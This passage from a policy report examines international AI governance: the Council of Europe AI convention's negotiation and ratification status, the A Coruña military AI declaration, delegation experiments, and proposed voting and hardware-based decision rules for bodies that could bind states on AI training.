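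Hoxtell describes the dispute that followed as a choice between two defaults. The EU wanted the treaty to cover private companies unless a government exempted them. The United States, supported by Britain, Canada and Japan, wanted it to exclude them unless a government chose to include them. The United States would agree to cover only companies acting for public authorities.

The two sides reversed roles on national security. The United States wanted the convention to cover it. American officials argued that governments that abuse human rights could otherwise join the treaty and excuse the abuses as security measures. EU governments had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act because the EU treaties leave it to each member state, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the convention.

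| Dispute | EU position | US position | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Cover them unless a party opts out | Leave them out unless a party opts in | Each party must address the risks they create and declare how |
| National security | Leave it out | Include it | Parties need not apply the convention, but must respect international law |

The final wording on companies is less one-sided than Hoxtell implies in concluding that the American position prevailed. Under Article 3, a party must either apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. It must also declare which method it has chosen, a requirement the Commission had pushed for. A party that chooses other measures still has wide discretion because the article does not define "appropriate". The party can also amend its declaration later.

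### Signed by 21, ratified by one

The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, of which only the EU had ratified.

| Signatories | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members | 15 | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
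| Other states | 5 | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay |
| EU | 1 | Ratified on 15 May 2026 |

The Council of Europe's June 2026 list also has the EU as the only party, but it leaves out Albania, which signed on 15 June. Earlier counts fit these dates. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) counted 18 countries and the EU in March 2026, with no ratifications. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) claims that Britain, France and Norway had ratified the treaty and that it would enter into force that November, but neither official list supports this. Other writers reach much higher totals by counting each EU member state as a signatory.

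The convention takes effect about three months after it has five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. The EU's 27 governments have together supplied only one ratification, the EU's own, which does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member. Acting as a bloc gave these governments influence over the text but has slowed its entry into force.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) suggests why others have waited to ratify. Ratification may require a parliamentary vote, agreement among ministries and new national laws. It would also create the Conference of the Parties, where members would review how each applies the treaty and gradually develop shared expectations. A signatory can already claim to support the treaty without submitting to that review. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose work Portfolio discusses, calls this "expressive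 hard law," meaning law that is binding in form but for now used mainly to send a signal.

Governments that wait to ratify also give up a say in the conference's rules of procedure, which the first parties will write. Hoxtell thinks some governments may ratify to gain a seat before those rules are settled. He considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. Trump has also rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, with which American negotiators had aligned the treaty's duties. The Biden administration signed the treaty two months before the 2024 election, possibly to constrain the next administration, but it did not succeed in doing so.

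### Did flexible wording buy more members?

Many EU governments, including France, Germany and Spain, told the Commission that wide membership mattered more than an ambitious text. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss official who chaired the talks, also wanted rules that states could adapt to their own laws. The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan had wanted more freedom in how they regulated companies, and all four signed the final text. The American delegates had said they could not sign without that freedom, so conceding it probably won at least one signature.

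The concession has so far brought the convention well-known signatories but no ratifications, so it has added no legal duties. The only party is the EU, which had argued for the stricter rule.

It is also hard to judge how much including reluctant states weakened the convention, because parties can choose different levels of commitment. Michael Gilligan argued in "Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?" (2004) that adding reluctant members weakens a treaty mainly when all members must follow the same policy. Norway declared on signing that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, and the American signature did not reduce that promise. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" instead. A uniform strict rule might have required more of Ukraine, or kept it out.

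Flexible wording still means that companies selling the same recruitment software could face detailed duties in one country and a voluntary code in another. It also lets a government that later wants to weaken its rules argue that its new measures are "appropriate". Civil society groups feared this during the negotiations because companies build and run much of the AI that can affect people's rights.

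The EU's ratification fits the depth objection closely. The EU declared that it would meet the convention's duties on private actors by carrying out the AI Act, which it had adopted before signing. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen wrote after the signing that the Act "goes global", according to Eunews. Even so, if the EU repealed the Act, which it could do by itself, it would have to meet the convention's duties in some other way or leave the convention.

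The list of signatories offers some support for Moravcsik's argument, since it includes many younger democracies. But seven of the 15 Council of Europe members on it, including Albania, Moldova and Ukraine, are candidates for EU membership. They would have to adopt the AI Act on joining, and signing the convention shows the EU that they intend to. They could have signed to help their bids for membership as easily as to restrain future governments. Ratification debates, once they take place, might help to separate the two motives.

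### The declaration at A Coruña

Governments sometimes decline to sign even non-binding texts, which suggests that legal duties are not all they fear. The summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, produced a non-binding declaration, "Pathways to Action". Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that about a third of the countries present agreed to it and that the United States and China did not.

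Dawn reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration on the day. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, counted 40 supporters later that month, and the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had grown to 45 by July. That list includes Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Pakistan, Turkey and Ukraine, but not India, Israel or Russia.

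| Summit | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 on the day, later 45 | No | No |

One of the declaration's 20 principles affirms human responsibility for weapons that use AI. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries moved ahead. This dilemma explains why governments are reluctant to accept limits on weapons better than it explains why they would refuse to sign the declaration, which they could sign and then ignore.

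Delegates told reporters that tension between the United States and its European allies had also made some countries hesitate. A government unsure of American policy may not want to make even a political commitment, since allies who fight together need compatible rules. The change of president is a likely explanation for the United States' own position, as it was at other AI forums. Turkey signed in A Coruña, yet seven months later it insisted in Geneva that the text on autonomous weapons created no new obligations. It may accept principles on military AI as long as they are not legally binding.

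### Experiments with elected representatives

There are few treaties to compare, and they differ in many ways. Researchers have therefore studied the problem through small experiments in which people make decisions for a group that could suffer a shared loss.

Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the basic game in 2008. Six students each received €40. In each of ten rounds they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, which stood for efforts to prevent dangerous climate change. If the fund reached €120, they kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they all lost that money with a probability they knew in advance. Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk of loss was 90 per cent, one of ten when it was 50 per cent, and none when it was 10 per cent.

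In "Humans Choose Representatives Who Enforce Cooperation in Social Dilemmas through Extortion" (2016), Milinski and colleagues let participants elect someone to play a social dilemma game on their behalf. After each game, participants could re-elect their representative or vote for someone else. They tended to choose selfish players, who contributed less than a fair share and did not give way. Fairer representatives made up almost all of the shortfall.

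In the 2008 game, an equal share of the €120 is €20 each. If two representatives give only €10 each, the other four must give €25 each and are left with €15. That is unfair, but it is better than a 90 per cent chance of losing everything. Everyone gained from avoiding the loss, and the selfish representatives' groups gained most. This supports Harstad's idea that a reluctant delegate can get a better deal. Voters who want to avert a shared danger may therefore still send a delegate who will make others contribute more.

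Doruk İriş, Jungmin Lee and Alessandro Tavoni studied how public pressure affects delegates in "Delegation and Public Pressure in a Threshold Public Goods Game" (2019). They divided participants into four teams, and each team elected a delegate by secret vote. The delegates then decided how much to contribute towards a shared target, and all risked a loss if their total fell short. Each delegate split their earnings equally with two teammates.

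Contributions were slightly lower when delegates made the decisions. They fell further when teammates could send their delegate messages suggesting an amount, even though the messages did not affect anyone's earnings. Delegates tended to follow the lower of the two suggestions. A delegate whose finance ministry wants to pay little and whose environment ministry wants to pay more may feel similar pressure, though governments usually settle that disagreement in their instructions before the meeting.

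Oliver Hauser and colleagues tested binding votes in "Cooperating with the Future" (2014). Five people shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. The pool refilled for the next group only if they took 50 or fewer in total; otherwise, later groups got nothing. When people chose individually, they almost always destroyed the resource, mainly because a minority took far too much. For example, if four people took a sustainable 10 each and the fifth took 20, the total would be 60.

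Hauser and colleagues then had each group vote and gave every member the median, or middle, of the five votes. If three people voted for 10 and two for 20, everyone got 10. Groups consistently preserved the resource under this rule. The vote restrained the greedy minority and reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did. It no longer preserved the resource when it bound only some members.

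An AI treaty resembles that last condition, because states that stay out can do as they like. But governments can refuse to join a treaty, whereas Hauser's participants could not refuse to take part in the binding vote. The experiment therefore supports the claim that binding limits work once they apply to everyone, but it does not show how to get governments to accept them. The participants also knew the limit of their shared resource, while governments do not know how much AI development would cause a disaster or whether any particular limit would prevent one.

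Most laboratory participants are students or, as in Hauser's study, people recruited online, and they play for small sums. For "The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining" (2014), Brad LeVeck and colleagues studied 102 policy and business leaders with an average of 21 years' experience. The leaders played a game in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. They were more likely than students to reject low offers. Experienced negotiators might therefore refuse to compensate for the selfish representatives in Milinski's game, and let the whole group take the loss.

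## What decision rules have been proposed for an AI body that could bind states?

The Council of Europe's convention binds a state only to the text it ratified. A body that limited AI training would have to change its rules faster than governments can ratify treaties, because developers need less and less computing to build a model of a given ability. Researchers have therefore proposed bodies that could keep issuing new decisions that bind their members. No government has adopted any of these proposals, but treaties on nuclear energy, chemical weapons and the ozone layer created comparable powers decades ago.

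The designs differ in who votes, what majority a decision needs, what happens if the members cannot decide, and whether officials may act before governments have sent instructions.

### A council of two

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people at every mental task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects such AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with current methods. Their draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (total arithmetic operations) and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

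An Executive Council governs the agreement, and its first members are the United States and China. It acts only by consensus, so both must agree to appoint officials, set the budget or amend the treaty. Other parties can recommend amendments and may be invited to debates, but they have no vote. An amendment takes effect for all parties once the council agrees on it.

Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can respond faster, and that no agreement would work without the two leading AI powers. They leave negotiators to decide who else gets a seat. Adding members would make the council more representative, but each would gain a veto, so the council could deadlock more easily.

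A technical body runs the agreement day to day, and each council member can veto its decisions. Its director-general serves a four-year term, renewable once. The council can recall the director-general, but neither power can do so alone. However, either power could refuse the director-general a second term, which creates the same pressure that renewable terms put on European judges.

The consensus rule is weakest on inspections. Any party may request a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a site where it suspects cheating, but the council must approve it by consensus. The draft does not exclude the accused state from that decision. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections of their own data centres, while a state outside the council would have to open its site within 24 hours.

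The draft partly makes up for this with continuous monitoring of declared chips and each power's own intelligence gathering. It also allows any party with credible evidence of a violation to take "Protective Actions", which can include sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. The party can act without waiting for the council, which reviews the action afterwards. If the party sits on the council, it could presumably block a finding against itself. Deadlock over an inspection could end with one state using force on its own judgement.

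### A limit lowered for thirty days

In urgent cases, the director-general can change the training limits without waiting for the council. The change takes effect at once and lasts thirty days, after which it needs the council's approval.

Suppose tests show that models trained with 6 × 10²³ FLOP can do much of the work of AI researchers. On day 0 the director-general lowers the limit from 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²³ FLOP. A company that had planned a run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP may no longer start it. On day 30 the United States wants to keep the lower limit but China refuses, so the emergency change lapses and the limit goes back to 10²⁴ FLOP.

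The company still needs permission, because its run is above 10²². Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and approve the run in writing, so the American inspector can refuse. A single refusal can therefore stop any large run, as well as restore the looser limit for everyone. The government that failed to keep the lower limit could enforce it one run at a time, at least until the other government retaliated by refusing runs that the first government wanted.

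The draft does not prohibit the director-general from reissuing the same emergency change on day 31, which could make a temporary power permanent. It is also unclear whether a council member could use its general veto over the technical body before the thirty days end.

Deadlock also favours whichever government wants looser limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a model that once required 9 × 10²⁴. The draft restricts the research behind this trend, but if the restrictions worked badly, a limit left unchanged by deadlock would permit more capable models every year.

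### Votes in proportion to investment

Other proposals would have states build advanced AI together and divide the votes by how much each invests. The usual model is Intelsat, the organisation that American allies and the United States set up in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how its votes worked. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically relevant mental work.)

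Each member's share of the vote was based on its expected use of the system. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the vote, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. It could block any decision, but fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 percentage points from other members. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement.

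Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so the United States needed some European support at first but could proceed with those three alone after 60 days. A European government holding out for a better offer knew when the United States would no longer need its votes. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

The American advantage was temporary. The allies had accepted it in return for a promise to renegotiate, and the permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent.

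*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which the research group Forethought published as work in progress, proposes a project with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later by buying a share.

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
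| Other eight founding members together | 15% |
| Reserved for countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other countries and to companies | 23% |

Most decisions need a simple majority of votes, which the United States would hold on its own. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. Any four of the other eight founders could therefore block a major decision that the United States wanted.

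The second condition matters because companies can buy shares but cannot vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, which is a two-thirds majority by itself. The draft treaty text attached to the proposal requires the two-thirds vote but omits the condition about founding members, so on this reading the allies would have no check on the United States.

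Forethought's proposal adds technical safeguards to voting. All founding members would hold switches that could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If the technology allows it, the model would also be encrypted and divided among the founders, and six of them would have to agree to unlock it. These measures would protect the allies if an American government ignored a vote, unless it had already made its own copy of the model.

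Weighting votes by investment suits a body that provides a service better than one that restrains its members. Intelsat's largest users had good reason to want the satellites to work. In a body that limits AI training, the same formula would give the most votes to the states with the most to lose from a limit. States with little money for AI would bear some of the risk and have almost no say.

### Rules built into AI chips

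Engineers can ignore a treaty that legally binds their state. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider building the decision rule into the hardware. Each AI chip would be sealed in with a second processor that checks computations against an agreed set of rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs. The second processor would accept new rules only if the required governments had signed them with their cryptographic keys.

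In the basic version, a small group of major states or blocs must all sign each new set of rules. The rules expire after, say, three months, and chips without valid rules lock down. A majority of the group can extend the old rules but cannot write new ones.

If one of five such states refuses to sign an update, the other four cannot impose the new rules, but any three of the five can extend the old ones so that the world's AI chips stay on. In a group of three, a majority is only two, so any two members could withhold their signatures and demand concessions from the third as the expiry date approached.

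Letting one signature extend the old rules would remove that threat, but after an accident all five might agree to a stricter rule while one secretly extended the old rule for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest having the chips report which rules they are running, though a government could claim that some of its chips had been lost.

The alternative is to let a supermajority write new rules. If there are 100 votes and a new rule needs 67, a state must hold 34 to block it alone. A bloc with 67 votes could slow down a type of chip used mainly by one country, either to punish that country in an unrelated dispute or to make it share its technology. Because its chips would enforce the decision, the outvoted government could not ignore it as it could a resolution.

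Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto for this reason. A minimum set of permitted uses that no vote could take away would make supermajority control easier to accept, but they consider it very hard to build into early versions. Some states, however, might want a majority to be able to restrain a country that was gaining too much power from AI. A government might agree to that if it did not know which country would be ahead.

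Leaving would be slow because a state would have to make new chips without the mechanism. This delay reassures the other states unless the one leaving has secretly learned to break the mechanism. It could then refuse to sign anything and use its own chips freely while everyone else's stayed restricted. Partly because of this risk, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that only verified compliance would probably be more stable, since the other side could respond to cheating immediately.

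### Inspections that go ahead unless states stop them

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, avoids the main weakness of the two-member council. Under Article IX, any party can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory. The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three-quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the requesting state nor the suspected state takes part in the decision.

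This is a *reversed default* because the inspection proceeds if the council stays silent, whereas under most rules silence would prevent it. The following table shows the difference for a council of 40 (the convention's actual council has 41 members).

| Rule | Votes needed | How many members can block the inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus to approve | No objections | 1 |
| Two-thirds of all members to approve | 27 in favour | 14, by voting no or abstaining |
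| Majority of all members to approve | 21 in favour | 20, by voting no or abstaining |
| Three-quarters of all members to stop | 30 against | 30, all voting no |

Suppose 12 members want the inspection, 18 oppose it and 10 have received no instructions and abstain. The inspection fails under any of the three approval rules but goes ahead under the reversed default, because the opponents are 12 votes short of the 30 needed to block it. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the council, the opponents need 30 of the remaining 38 votes. A government also gains little by sending an unusually stubborn delegate, since one more vote against rarely changes the result.

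As far as is publicly known, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that accuses another and finds nothing loses credibility and may face a request in return. Inspectors may also enter too late, because the convention lets the inspected state keep them outside the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. The unused power may still deter cheating, but nobody can measure how much.

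The largest powers accepted the rule with reservations. The American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse a challenge inspection that may threaten national security. A refusal would break the treaty but would be legal under American law. Governments would probably want a similar exception for data centres used by intelligence agencies.

States have used a reversed default against great powers' wishes at least once. In 2015 the UN Security Council agreed to lift sanctions on Iran, with a condition called *snapback*. If a participant in the nuclear deal reported serious non-compliance, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025. Only four of the Council's 15 members supported a resolution to continue the relief,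 and the sanctions returned in September.

Russia and China rejected the outcome as legally void. An earlier American attempt in 2020 failed because most Council members held that the United States had lost the right to use the procedure when it left the deal. A reversed default removes the need for a majority, but states can still dispute whether anyone triggered it properly.

### Majority findings at the atomic energy agency

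The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its board has 35 members with one vote each. Under the agency's 1956 Statute, the board needs a two-thirds majority for the budget but decides most other questions by a majority of those present and voting, not counting abstentions.

The board has found six states in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq in 1991, Romania in 1992, North Korea in 1993, Libya in 2004, Iran in 2005 and Syria in 2011. The vote on Syria was 17 to 6 with 11 abstentions, so it passed with the support of fewer than half of the members. In June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against both resolutions.

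An AI agency with this rule could find a violation even if a great power objected, but the finding would not make anyone comply. The IAEA's board, for example, reports breaches to the Security Council, where each permanent member has a veto. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran in 2006 but took no action on Syria. When North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, the board could only report the refusal.

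This division of tasks probably explains why great powers accept majority voting on the board, since they keep control of the punishment even if they lose the vote on the facts. It also lets the inspectors do routine work without a political decision each time, because the state has already agreed to regular visits. The IAEA has no equivalent of the director-general's thirty-day power to impose new limits on everyone.

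### Ozone limits that bind the outvoted

The Montreal Protocol goes furthest in letting a majority create new duties. Under Article 2, its parties can tighten the timetable for phasing out a listed chemical by an *adjustment*, which binds every party without ratification. They must first seek consensus. If that fails, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote of those present and voting, along with separate majorities of developing countries and of the other parties.

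Suppose 100 developing and 50 industrialised countries vote on an adjustment, and 95 of the developing countries and 10 of the industrialised ones support it. It has 105 votes, more than the 100 needed for two-thirds, but it fails because it lacks a majority among the industrialised countries. The original 1987 text instead required the majority to represent at least half of all consumption of the controlled chemicals, which favoured the heaviest users.

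The parties adopted adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, always by consensus, and have never used their power to outvote a party. The threat of a vote may still have made holdouts more willing to settle, as it does in the EU Council. But substitutes for many of the chemicals were also becoming cheaper, which may have made agreement easier too.

Parties can also use this power only to adjust the limits on chemicals already in the treaty. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it, so a state knows in advance which industries a vote could affect. An AI treaty could likewise let a majority change a computing threshold but require ratification for a new kind of restriction, such as a ban on certain research. The 2025 draft lets its council of two make both kinds of change.

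Separate majorities would be harder to copy. If the group of leading AI states contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto again. With three members, two could outvote the third, which is the outcome a great power would fear most.

A state that lost such a vote would normally be bound by the adjustment for about six months, even if it gave notice of withdrawal on the day it learned of the change. An adjustment normally takes effect six months after parties receive formal notice, but leaving the protocol takes a year.

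### What each design would ask of a great power

| Design | Can it bind a great power that objects? | Speed | Protection for outvoted states | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China council | For up to 30 days in urgent cases | Immediate in urgent cases; otherwise depends on both members | Almost none for states without a seat | 12 months' notice, with removal or disabling of large chip clusters |
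| Votes by investment | Not the United States, which can block every decision | Fast when a simple majority is enough | Founders' consent, shutdown switches and divided models | No withdrawal clause in the draft |
| Chip rules, all must sign | No, if it is one of the signatories | Slow for new rules | A veto for signatories only | Gradual, by making other chips |
| Chip rules, supermajority | Yes, unless it holds enough votes to block | Faster | Weak without guaranteed uses | Gradual, by making other chips |
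| IAEA board | On findings, but not on sanctions | One board meeting | Veto in the Security Council for permanent members and their friends | Three months' notice under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty |
| Chemical weapons inspections | Yes, in law | 12 hours to stop a request | Council can stop abusive requests | 90 days' notice |
| Ozone adjustments | Yes, in law | Usually six months after notice | Separate majorities for two groups of states | One year's notice, after four years of membership |

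Only the first four designs were written for AI, and three of them give a veto to at least one great power. The older treaties leave great powers more exposed, but in narrower fields and with less at stake for their economies. rosehadshar (2026) found in *Lit review of some international organisations* that the strictest voting rules usually cover money, security or amendments. That survey is informal and relies heavily on conversations with language models, but the pattern it found fits the cases here. Limits on AI training would involve both money and security.

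The 2025 draft also restricts exit more than any of the older treaties. A departing state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters under the supervision of the technical body and council members, and it could still face protective actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues want this barrier because one state's departure could restart the race. But a government that expects to be trapped may refuse to join, and one strong enough to leave may not hand over its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, citing North Korea, which left the non-proliferation treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

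A mixed design could reduce the need for agreement where delay is most dangerous. Inspections could go ahead unless most members objected, and an emergency limit could remain until the council voted to lift it. In the earlier example, China's refusal on day 30 would leave the lower limit in place. This design would favour caution over continued development, so a government that expected to win the AI race would have the most reason to reject it. The design would also give great influence to a director-general whom neither power could remove alone.

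Such a rule can still fail if states keep a veto over something it depends on. Since 1995, World Trade Organization members have had to adopt a dispute panel's ruling unless they all agree to reject it, and they have never rejected one. But any member can block the appointment of appeal judges, which requires consensus. The United States did so until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear new appeals. A government that loses a case can now keep the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that cannot be heard. Similarly, either member of the proposed AI council could disable the thirty-day power by refusing to agree on a director-general, unless the treaty kept the previous one in office until both had accepted a successor.
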